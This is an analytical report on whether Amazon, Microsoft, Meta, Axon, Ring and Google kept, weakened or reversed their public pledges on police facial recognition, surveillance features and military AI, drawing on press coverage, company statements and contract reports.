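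These rules would have no purpose if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency. Amazon may have kept them for when it lifts the moratorium, or it may not count some agencies, perhaps including the FBI, as police departments. Its terms define a law enforcement agency as a government body devoted mainly to criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, but do not define "police department". Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that a company in this position can decide for itself what its promise means.

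Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, made a more serious accusation. He alleged in a British employment case that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Biometric Update received documents from the case stating that the technology had already been deployed on the millions of mugshots in the Police National Database, but could not verify this. In its article *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, an AWS spokesman denied any breach of the moratorium. There is also evidence against the claim about the database. The algorithm that the Home Office contracted for police to use with it was made by Cognitec, a specialist company, rather than Amazon.

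Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* cites a separate Financial Times report that UK police kept and used Rekognition after the announcement. It notes in Amazon's defence that the company never publicly promised to close existing police accounts. This is a weak defence, because Amazon had announced a moratorium on police *use*. If UK police used the face-matching functions in criminal investigations, they were doing what even the narrower version of the moratorium forbids. Forrest says Amazon dismissed him for raising concerns, and Amazon says it dismissed him for gross misconduct. The tribunal is deciding an employment dispute, so its ruling might not settle what the police did with the software.

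Amazon weakened its pledge. It first did so by 26 June 2020, when its terms limited the pledge to criminal investigations, which Amazon did not announce as a change. Amazon's indefinite extension of the pledge counts in its favour, and no sale or police use that breaks the narrower promise has been confirmed. Its record would look worse if the FBI turned out to be matching faces with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, because an ordinary reader in 2020 would have counted the FBI as police.

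### Microsoft and its exceptions

Microsoft gave up little at first because it had no US police customers for facial recognition. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, complained to Vanian that Microsoft was promoting state bills that would legitimise and expand police use of the technology. State bills could not have met Microsoft's condition of a national law, but they show that the company wanted a regulated market rather than a permanent ban.

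Microsoft later turned its promise into rules for customers. On 21 June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply before using face recognition in its Azure cloud services, and gave existing customers a year to get approval. It also withdrew tools meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from their face. Approval now depends on the use the customer registers, and Microsoft limits access to customers and partners who work directly with its account teams. This makes the police ban easier to enforce, because a police department can't get access just by opening an account.

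In May 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. An early version seemed to bar US police departments from using the service at all. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Microsoft had accidentally left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", which it then added. Police could still use the service for other tasks, such as drafting reports. The correction did not weaken the 2020 promise, which covered only facial recognition.

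The same terms barred law enforcement everywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, such as identifying passers-by with a body-worn or dashboard camera. This was the only one of the American restrictions to apply worldwide, although TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* described the change as extending them all. Police outside the United States can still use Azure for facial recognition in other ways.

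The ban was still in Microsoft's documentation in June 2026, and Microsoft has not announced any change since. Anyone who sets up the face service in Azure must agree not to use it "by or for" a US police department. In the same document, Microsoft summarises its promise as lasting until "strong regulation, grounded in human rights, has been enacted", whereas Smith had asked for a national law. A state law or a federal agency's rules might count as strong regulation, so the new wording could make it easier for Microsoft to end the ban. Microsoft hasn't used the wording that way, and the difference may just be loose drafting.

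Microsoft's list of approved government uses shows more clearly which uses the promise still allows. Officials may use one-to-many matching to help prosecute or defend a suspect who has already been apprehended, as long as the suspect is an adult and the country has an independent judiciary. They may also use it in emergencies that threaten life and to identify missing people or crime victims. A police force in France or Japan could presumably qualify. The ban in this documentation, like the one in Microsoft's code of conduct, does not name federal agencies, so the Drug Enforcement Administration might also qualify.

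There is some evidence that Microsoft refuses police requests for facial recognition. In 2023 it reported vetoing a California police department's request for real-time recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update. The article does not date the request, which may have come before the pledge.

Microsoft kept its promise and has announced no change to it, despite business pressure as US police continued to buy facial recognition from other companies. Our confidence in this verdict is moderate. Microsoft has repeated the ban in several documents over six years, but outsiders can't inspect its customer list. A sale to a federal agency would change the verdict to "kept by narrow reading."

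### Did police lose access?

On the day of his announcement, Smith gave a reason to doubt that such promises would achieve much. He said it would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens if every responsible company ceded the market to companies "not prepared to take a stance". Smith had a business reason to say this, since his company wanted to sell to police under a future law, but he was right that other sellers existed. Clearview AI was already selling hundreds of law enforcement agencies a face-search system built from images scraped from millions of websites, according to The Next Web's *IBM won't develop facial recognition tech for mass surveillance anymore*.

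Of the three companies, Amazon was the most likely to have taken away a tool that police were using, but a department that lost Rekognition could buy from a specialist. The specialists, which supply most police systems, made no comparable promise in that week of June 2020. Other well-known companies, including Meta, Axon and Ring, withdrew surveillance features.

Police facial recognition has become a large business in the UK without the American cloud companies as its main suppliers. UK forces mostly use software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST. In 2024 they ran 252,798 searches for people in images they already had, and live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales. A change of supplier can help or harm the people being searched, depending on the supplier. In tests commissioned by the Home Office, Cognitec's algorithm performed significantly differently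 by gender, skin colour and age at one threshold, while Idemia's did not vary significantly between groups. The 2020 promises could not address these differences, because each company could restrict only its own products.

The ACLU filed two lawsuits in 2026 over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect face matches, one in Maryland in April and one in Florida in June (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Police still have the technology and still make the kind of mistake that critics warned about before 2020. The promises may have slowed its spread a little or made some departments more cautious about buying it, but the evidence here doesn't show either effect.

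Amazon and Microsoft had both asked for a law on police use of facial recognition, which could have covered every vendor at once. When Amazon wrote that Congress appeared ready to act, Democrats had just introduced a police reform bill that would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*. The bill did not become law, and Congress has passed no national law on the subject since.

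The lack of a law affected the two pledges differently. Amazon's had a fixed term, so in 2021 the company had to either extend it or let it lapse. Microsoft had promised not to sell until a law passed, so its pledge continued by default, and the company could not start selling without breaking it.

On 25 September 2026, five Democratic lawmakers reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The bill would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance systems without Congress's explicit authorisation, and would require states to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). If it passed, Microsoft could argue that its condition for selling facial recognition to police had been met, but far fewer police departments would be able to buy it.

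## Did Meta, Axon and Ring stay away from surveillance features they had withdrawn?

Meta, Axon and Ring each removed a feature from their own products or kept one out, whereas the cloud companies in 2020 restricted who could buy a tool. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, and Ring is Amazon's doorbell-camera business. Outsiders can check this kind of promise more easily than a ban on sales to police, because a company that brings a feature back normally has to launch it, which customers and reporters can see.

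### Meta's billion face templates

Facebook's old Face Recognition system looked for users' faces in other people's photos to suggest whom to tag and to tell users when they appeared in a picture. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Jerome Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president of AI, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* on 2 November, "We're shutting down the Face Recognition system on Facebook." He said the company would also delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Nothing public suggests that Meta kept them.

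Pesenti gave "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules as reasons for ending face recognition on Facebook. *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system* (Ortutay, 2021) lists misuse by governments and police among the concerns, and The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* (2021) also mentions a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Meta was answering years of criticism rather than one scandal, so its decision fits the idea of a backlash pledge less well than the promises of June 2020 do. The decision also left blind users with less informative automatic image descriptions, which had been able to name someone in about 4 percent of photos and no longer could.

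Beyond closing one system, Pesenti described a "company-wide move away from this kind of broad identification". He said Meta would still use face recognition for purposes such as getting people back into locked accounts, verifying identity and preventing fraud. Meta would also explore face recognition that runs on a person's own device for its "future computing platforms and devices". He wrote that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use" for such applications.

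In October 2024 Meta started testing face matching again, for purposes Pesenti had listed. To catch scam adverts that use a celebrity's picture as bait, its software compares the face in a suspect advert with the celebrity's profile pictures. People who have lost a hijacked account can send a video selfie for a similar comparison. Meta says it deletes the facial data after each comparison. Neither use breaks the 2021 promise. But in many countries Meta enrolled celebrities automatically and let them opt out, which is hard to reconcile with Pesenti's assurance that people would control whether Meta's software recognised them.

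Smart glasses that tell the wearer who a stranger is are much harder to reconcile with the promise, because they would be about as broad a form of identification as one could build. Meta tried to include face recognition in its first camera-equipped Ray-Bans in 2021 but dropped it over technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). The article also cites a February 2026 New York Times report that Meta was planning Name Tag, a feature that would identify people and give the wearer information about them through Meta's AI assistant.

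The Times had obtained an internal memo from Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division. The division planned to launch Name Tag "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups it expected to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns". It wanted to release the feature at a conference for the blind before offering it to everyone. Blind people, who had lost the named photo descriptions in 2021, could benefit from it more than anyone, and launching there would also have made it awkward to criticise. Meta said publicly that it would take a "thoughtful approach", according to Tech Brew's *Meta does an about-face*.

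In Baron and Diermeier's terms, whoever wrote the memo apparently expected the harm from defying critics to be low for a while and wanted to use the opportunity. Companies rarely put this in writing, or outsiders rarely get to read it. The memo is only one document, though, and it doesn't show that Meta's leadership had approved the launch.

*Wired Found Code For An Unreleased Facial Recognition Feature* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 4 June 2026 that WIRED had found facial recognition code in Meta AI, the companion app for Meta's smart glasses. The code had been there since January, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). It could turn faces captured by the glasses into biometric signatures and store the ones it did not recognise on the wearer's device. Meta had not activated the code, but the app had more than 50 million downloads,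 and during those months the company was saying it had made no final decision about face recognition.

Meta removed the face-recognition code from its smart glasses app a day after WIRED reported on it. The company denied that the timing was related and said that what WIRED had found "does not exist", presumably meaning a finished feature rather than the code. Miller (2026), in *Meta Quietly Removes Face-Recognition Code From Its Smart Glasses App*, noted that Meta drew little attention to the removal. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credited public outcry. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against face recognition and tends to publicize its successes, but their explanation is more plausible than Meta's denial because the code had been in the app for about five months before the report. Meta had not yet released the feature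 when it removed the code.

Meta also had a legal reason for caution. Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data, and lets individuals sue. Meta settled the Illinois class action for $650 million in 2021 and a case brought by the state of Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024. The Texas settlement came almost three years after the shutdown, so it can't have caused it, but it may have made Meta more careful about the glasses. Consent is harder to get with glasses, because passersby can't tick a box to opt in as Facebook users can. But the two settlements together came to less than two weeks of Meta's 2024 profit. Tech Brew points out that the glasses have sold in the millions, and a company that expects them to become a large business might decide it can afford another settlement.

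Meta had kept its main promise as of June 2026. It had closed the Facebook system and had not launched anything that identifies strangers, though the memo leaves little confidence that this will last. It has done less well on its promise to be public about intended use. Meta could argue that code nobody can run has no use to disclose, so it has kept that promise on a narrow reading since January 2026. But it did not announce the software, and a reader of the 2021 post would have expected to hear about it from Meta rather than from WIRED.

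### Axon and "at this time"

Axon had a commercial reason to want face recognition well before it promised not to use it. Body cameras were getting cheaper, and the company was turning to software subscriptions for police forces. Real-time face recognition could help sell those subscriptions, according to MPR News' *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018).

In April 2018 Axon set up an AI ethics board of outside experts. A coalition of civil rights groups immediately wrote to the board's members, urging them to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical, according to Biometric Update's *Police body camera maker Axon weighs implementation of real-time facial recognition*. The coalition also doubted that the board could be legitimate without people who live in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Most of the civil liberties and racial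 justice advocates Axon invited to join had declined.

The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board could advise Axon but not veto a product. In its first report (2019), the board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". It wrote that, at a minimum, the technology should become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups before anyone deployed it, and that no jurisdiction should adopt it without an open democratic process. The board asked Axon to commit not to proceed with developing face-matching products, either for cameras or for Evidence.com, where police store their footage.

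Axon promised less. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said on 27 June 2019 that the company "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. This left Axon free to do research and to change its mind, as Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* reported at the time.

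But Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) gave the public a broader version of the promise, announcing that Axon had "agreed to keep face recognition technology from its products". The Policing Project was well placed to describe the promise, because Barry Friedman, who founded it at New York University, was on Axon's ethics board and later chaired it. An ordinary reader would probably have taken the promise to mean that Axon's cameras would not recognise faces until the technology was reliable and fair.

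Lawmakers were also restricting face recognition. San Francisco had banned city use of face surveillance in May, and a California bill proposed to keep biometric technology off police cameras, as EFF pointed out when it welcomed Axon's decision. The state imposed that ban for three years from January 2020. So for part of the time that Axon kept its promise, it could not have sold the feature to police in California, the most populous state, anyway.

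The board fell apart over a different product, a drone carrying a Taser. In spring 2022 its members voted 8–4 against even a small pilot. On 2 June, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger proposal to station such drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said, "I begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board. Axon had committed to consult it, and three years before the announcement the members had praised the company as fastidious about such commitments.

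Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they listed the absence of face recognition from Axon's products among their achievements. Axon halted the drone plan, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, though it later bought a company that makes military drones. The resignations therefore stopped the plan, at least for a time, but they also removed most of the people who had reason to remind Axon of what it had said in 2019.

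### The Edmonton trial

Axon returned to face matching on 3 December 2025, when up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing cameras with the feature. They were the first in the world to test Axon's version, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Whenever a camera was actively recording, the software ran in a "Silent Mode" that sent no alerts to officers on the street. Trained colleagues reviewed possible matches later.

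The cameras looked for people on two watch lists. One held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed or likely to escape, among other categories, and the other held 724 people wanted on serious warrants, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The software uses one-to-many matching, as a mugshot search does, but it checks many more faces against a much shorter list. If it made one false match per million comparisons, officers who filmed a thousand people on neither list could expect about seven false matches. The actual error rate isn't public, and Friedman has called on Axon to disclose its evaluations.

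Smith (2025) announced the change openly in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, the day before the trial. His reasons were that the technology had become significantly more accurate, that rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police kept asking for it. He also cited polls, including one in which 78 percent of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people. People can believe that face recognition works without wanting it on police body cameras, so the poll is weak support for that use. Smith described the trial as early field research, "not a launch", and said Axon would apply the results to later evaluations, "including within the United States".

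Competition doesn't seem to have forced Axon to return to face recognition. Its closest rival, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it could also put face recognition into body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. Motorola did not rule out doing so in the future. Axon had recently beaten Motorola to a contract with Canada's national police force without the feature.

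The trial was premature by the board's 2019 conditions. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The public learned of the trial a day before it started. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and said they needed her approval before going ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that they only had to submit the assessment. The commission that oversees the police had looked at the project in September and raised no objection.

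In Axon's defence, the only way to find out whether a technology has improved is to test it, and a silent trial with later human review is a fairly cautious test. Friedman agreed that "a pilot is a great idea", but objected that this one lacked transparency and accountability, and that Axon had simply found a police force willing to go ahead.

A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week during the trial, and the police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police were to report on the results before taking further action, and the commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, as Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted.

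Axon weakened its pledge, first departing from it on 3 December 2025, and announced the change. The pledge now rules out a commercial launch but allows police to try the cameras on the public. I don't call this a reversal because Axon never promised to stay away for good, and Smith still says the company will not deploy the technology until it has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. If Axon starts selling the cameras without that evidence, the verdict would change to "reversed". That verdict would also be defensible now, especially for anyone who relied on the Policing Project's broader version of the pledge.

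### Ring's police requests

Ring runs an app called Neighbors, where people share videos from their doorbell cameras. Until June 2021, police who wanted footage asked Ring, which passed the request on to homeowners in the area. After that, police had to ask publicly in the app, using a tool called Request for Assistance. Ring made this change in response to backlash and privacy concerns, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon's finally put a stop to the one thing*.

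Ring then closed the tool. Kuhn (2024) announced on 24 January, in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post*, that police and fire departments would "no longer be able to use the RFA tool to request and receive video". The announcement came near the end of a post mostly about sharing videos of pets and bears. Kuhn gave no particular reason for the closure, as GeekWire's *Ring ends feature that let police ask users for videos* pointed out, and made no promise about the future. This makes it a borderline pledge, but it was still a public statement about what police could not do in the app, and it followed years of criticism on that subject.

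Ring stayed away from police requests for footage for a little over a year. In April 2025 Ring and Axon announced a partnership that would let police ask for footage again, through a feature called Community Requests. An officer sends the request through Axon's evidence software, Ring shows it to users near the scene, and those who agree send in their video. Axon now handles the evidence, but sharing is still voluntary, and a homeowner would see much the same thing as in 2023. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had returned to run the company that spring and wanted it to focus on fighting crime again, so the pressure came at least partly from inside the company.

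In October 2025 Ring announced a similar link with Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras to police. The following February, Ring's Super Bowl advert showed AI searching a neighbourhood's cameras for a lost dog. The advert led to an outcry about AI-powered surveillance, according to Tech Brew, and within days Ring and Flock cancelled their plan, before exchanging any video. Ring said the work would take more time and resources than expected. It kept its arrangement with Axon.

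Ring reversed its pledge, starting with a partnership with Axon in April 2025 that it announced as a new service. The Request for Assistance tool has stayed closed, so Ring has kept the literal terms of the pledge. But police can again ask Ring users for video through the app, and few people who welcomed the 2024 announcement were concerned only with that particular tool.

### What slowed them down?

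The three cases don't show that deleting data or closing a product keeps a company away from a surveillance feature longer than a statement alone, even though the company would have to rebuild what it removed.

| Company | What it gave up | Time before it moved back | Response to new criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | A working tool in its app | About 15 months | Cancelled the Flock link, kept the Axon one |
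| Meta | A working system and over a billion templates | Just over four years to unactivated code; no launch by June 2026 | Removed the code |
| Axon | A product it had not yet sold | Nearly six and a half years | Went ahead with the trial |

Axon waited longest, although it had given up nothing it was already selling, while Ring closed a product and was the first to come back. Ring's request tool was little more than a form and a notification, so the company could easily rebuild it with a partner. Axon was waiting for software that might work on a moving camera in poor light, so the state of the technology probably explains some of its delay. The order in the table is weak evidence about closures in general, because it covers only three companies with very different products.

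Meta's deletion of its face templates is mostly reversible, though it looks permanent. Facebook still has the photos, so Meta could make new templates from them with some computing. In Illinois, at least, it would have to ask the people who had opted in for their consent again, and each refusal would make a product that names faces less useful. Deletion therefore probably delays a return most where a law requires consent. Without such a law, a company that keeps the photos gives up fairly little by deleting the templates.

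New criticism has been more effective than the original promises at stopping these features. Axon dropped its drone plan within days of the resignations, Meta removed its code a day after WIRED's report and Ring cancelled the Flock link within days of its advert. None of the companies said it was honouring an earlier promise, and Meta and Ring either denied or did not mention a connection with the criticism. The old promises may still have helped indirectly. Meta's glasses drew more attention because the company had once given up face recognition, which is why Tech Brew called its article an "about-face".

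The companies gave up little beyond the parts that had attracted attention. Police can still send requests to Ring users through Axon. Meta removed the code but did not promise to abandon the feature. Criticism from a privacy commissioner and the former chair of Axon's ethics board did not stop the Edmonton trial.

Timing may explain part of that difference. Anyone with the right skills can inspect a phone app, and WIRED found Meta's code before Meta had switched it on. The Edmonton trial was due to last less than a month, and its critics heard about it the day before it started. The trial had long been over when CBC News published internal documents in April 2026 that named Corsight as the supplier of the face-matching software.

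## How did Google's 2018 promise to stay out of weapons end?

Google promised to keep its AI out of weapons mainly because its own employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of targeting. In most of the earlier cases, the pressure came from outside the companies. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. People outside Google also objected. Fortune (2018) described a petition in which tech workers urged Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to stay out of "the business of war".

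*Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported that, about a week before publishing its principles, Google said it would not renew the Maven contract. This was less than the cancellation its staff had asked for. On 7 June Pichai published seven principles for AI and a list of four applications that Google would not pursue. The list is a clear case of a backlash pledge because it came two months after the petition and addressed the same subject.

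### What the 2018 text ruled out

Google said it would "not design or deploy AI" in four areas:

- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", although Google would still go ahead with risky work if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury;
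- technologies that collect or use data for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Some of these phrases left Google a lot of room for interpretation. The principal purpose of a missile's guidance system is to injure people, but a cloud server or a program that labels objects in video has many purposes. Google could sell either to an army without obviously breaking the weapons clause. Governments have no agreed list of surveillance norms, so Google would have had to decide which ones counted.

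Google's promise also allowed it to work with the armed forces. Just below the list, Google wrote that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas". Its examples were cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

It is unclear whether the new text would have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that software for sorting video mainly saves analysts time. An employee who signed the petition could have replied that identifying objects for a drone crew "directly facilitates" injury. Most people who followed the story would have sided with the employee, because Google published the list to settle the dispute over Maven.

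Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, which gave it some justification for later revisions, though few readers would have expected it to drop the list of uses it had ruled out altogether.

### From Maven to Nimbus

In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google's AI lab in protest in 2026, credits the principles with that decision (Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Google did give them as one reason, but it also said that parts of the work were beyond its government certifications, so it may have had little chance of winning.

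Google was soon bidding for Pentagon work again. After the Pentagon cancelled its JEDI cloud contract, Google competed for a place on the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In December 2022 it became one of four companies that could compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. The 2018 pledge allowed military work outside weapons, so Google could provide storage and computing without breaking it. But Google's willingness to join a contract with "Warfighting" in its name shows how much its attitude had changed since 2018.

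Project Nimbus also made the principles harder to uphold. Under this $1.2 billion deal, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud services to its public bodies. The contract forbids the companies from shutting down the services or denying them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Under those terms, Google could object if an Israeli agency used its AI in a weapon, but it could not cut the agency off.

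Google has said that its work for Israel is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence, as Breese notes. But Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes the contract as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. Both accounts can be true if those customers use the tools for ordinary office work. The contract doesn't show how the customers used the tools, so it is not enough to prove that Google breached the weapons clause. However, Google had signed terms that made the clause very hard to apply.

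Employees protested against Nimbus for years, with much less success than the earlier protests against Maven. In April 2024 some held sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people within days and more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted its workplaces. Organisers put the total number fired at about 50.

The following month about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of the lab's staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts (GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*). The contracts were a particular grievance because, according to Turner, Google had promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that the military would never use the lab's AI. The signatories asked for an investigation into military customers' use of DeepMind's technology and for a new governance body. Google had taken no decisive action by the time TechRadar's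 *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* covered the letter.

Google alone decided what its 2018 promise meant, and the request for a new body pointed to this weakness. In March 2019 the company announced an outside advisory council on AI, then dissolved it about a week later amid staff protests over one of its members. That left Google's own reviewers to apply the principles, and outsiders seldom learned what the reviewers approved or refused.

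### The deletion

On 4 February 2025 Google published *Responsible AI*, a post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Most of the post is about Google's annual report on AI and a new version of its safety framework. Further down, Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google was updating its AI principles to focus on "three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

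They reasoned that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it. They also described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

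The post did not mention that Google had deleted its list of things it would not do, which makes this a silent revision. Readers had to compare the new principles with the old ones to notice the deletion. By the next day, Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) had compared the deleted section with its replacement.

The change affected each clause differently.

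| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Go ahead with risky work only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" | Mostly kept, and now the main test for all work |
| Weapons | No AI whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No equivalent | Deleted |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent | Deleted |
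| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" them | Weakened |
| Military work | Allowed outside weapons, with five examples | National security named among the uses of AI | No area excluded |
| General or custom tools | Consider whether Google is supplying general-purpose tools or custom ones | Consider whether the work needs "bespoke research and development" | Kept |

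Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying they had always fundamentally been about weighing benefits against harms. That roughly describes the clause on overall harm, but the clauses on weapons and surveillance ruled out some work regardless of the benefits. Turner pointed out the contradiction to colleagues on his last day, and reports that many of them were disappointed. He argues that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later.

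Human Rights Watch, EPIC and the NYU Stern centre criticised the change. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, said he was "very disappointed". He had no inside information, but speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons for the United States.

Google reversed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, about six years and eight months after making them. This was the first clear departure from the promises, since the earlier contracts were questionable under their wording but did not demonstrably break them.

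### What Google has sold since

In July 2025, five months after Google deleted the pledge, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced AI contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

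In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini models. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at the start (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Much of their use is presumably office work that the 2018 promise would have allowed.

Gemini's move onto classified networks is harder to square with the old promise. Late in April 2026 Google amended its existing contract to let the Pentagon use the models there for "any lawful government purpose", as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported. Google has not published the contract, so most of what outsiders know about its limits comes from a report in The Information, which Turner quotes:

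- The two sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second and third terms undercut the first. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), lawyers and other experts said that the wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do.

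A Google spokesperson told Axios, for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that the company was committed to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Even if Google could enforce this, it would cover much less than the 2018 promise did. The new wording narrows the weapons clause to autonomous weapons that lack human oversight. It also limits the surveillance clause, which protected people everywhere, at least in principle, to domestic surveillance, leaving out everyone the American military might watch abroad. The wording could also be read as allowing mass surveillance at home as long as a human oversees it.

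To keep to the 2018 weapons clause under the classified deal, Google would have needed a way to find out about and stop uses such as choosing targets. Google could have said that Gemini is a general-purpose tool whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, but the clause also covered "implementation", and a Pentagon team that used Gemini to choose targets would be implementing it to facilitate injury. The test that Google kept also depends on knowing how Gemini is used, as Turner notes, because Google can't weigh the benefits and risks of uses it never hears about.

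Google has turned down at least one weapons project since deleting the promise. On 11 February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after submitting one of the successful entries. Records reviewed by Bloomberg show that an internal ethics review preceded the decision, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. The Next Web distinguished supplying tools from building weapons, but doubted that the distinction means much on a classified network where the customer can use the tools for any lawful purpose. Still, the episode suggests that Google's reviewers sometimes refuse weapons work even without a published rule against it. Because the review was private, Google could decide differently next time without outsiders knowing.

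In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and thousands of other individuals also signed a separate public pledge not to "participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons". Turner argues that supplying unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons counts as support. A signatory could answer that failing to forbid a use is different from helping with it, and that Gemini is not yet part of any known autonomous weapon. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run on a device like a drone. DeepMind's pledge is therefore closer to untested than broken, but the contract leaves Google little way to keep it if the military later wants to use Gemini in such weapons.

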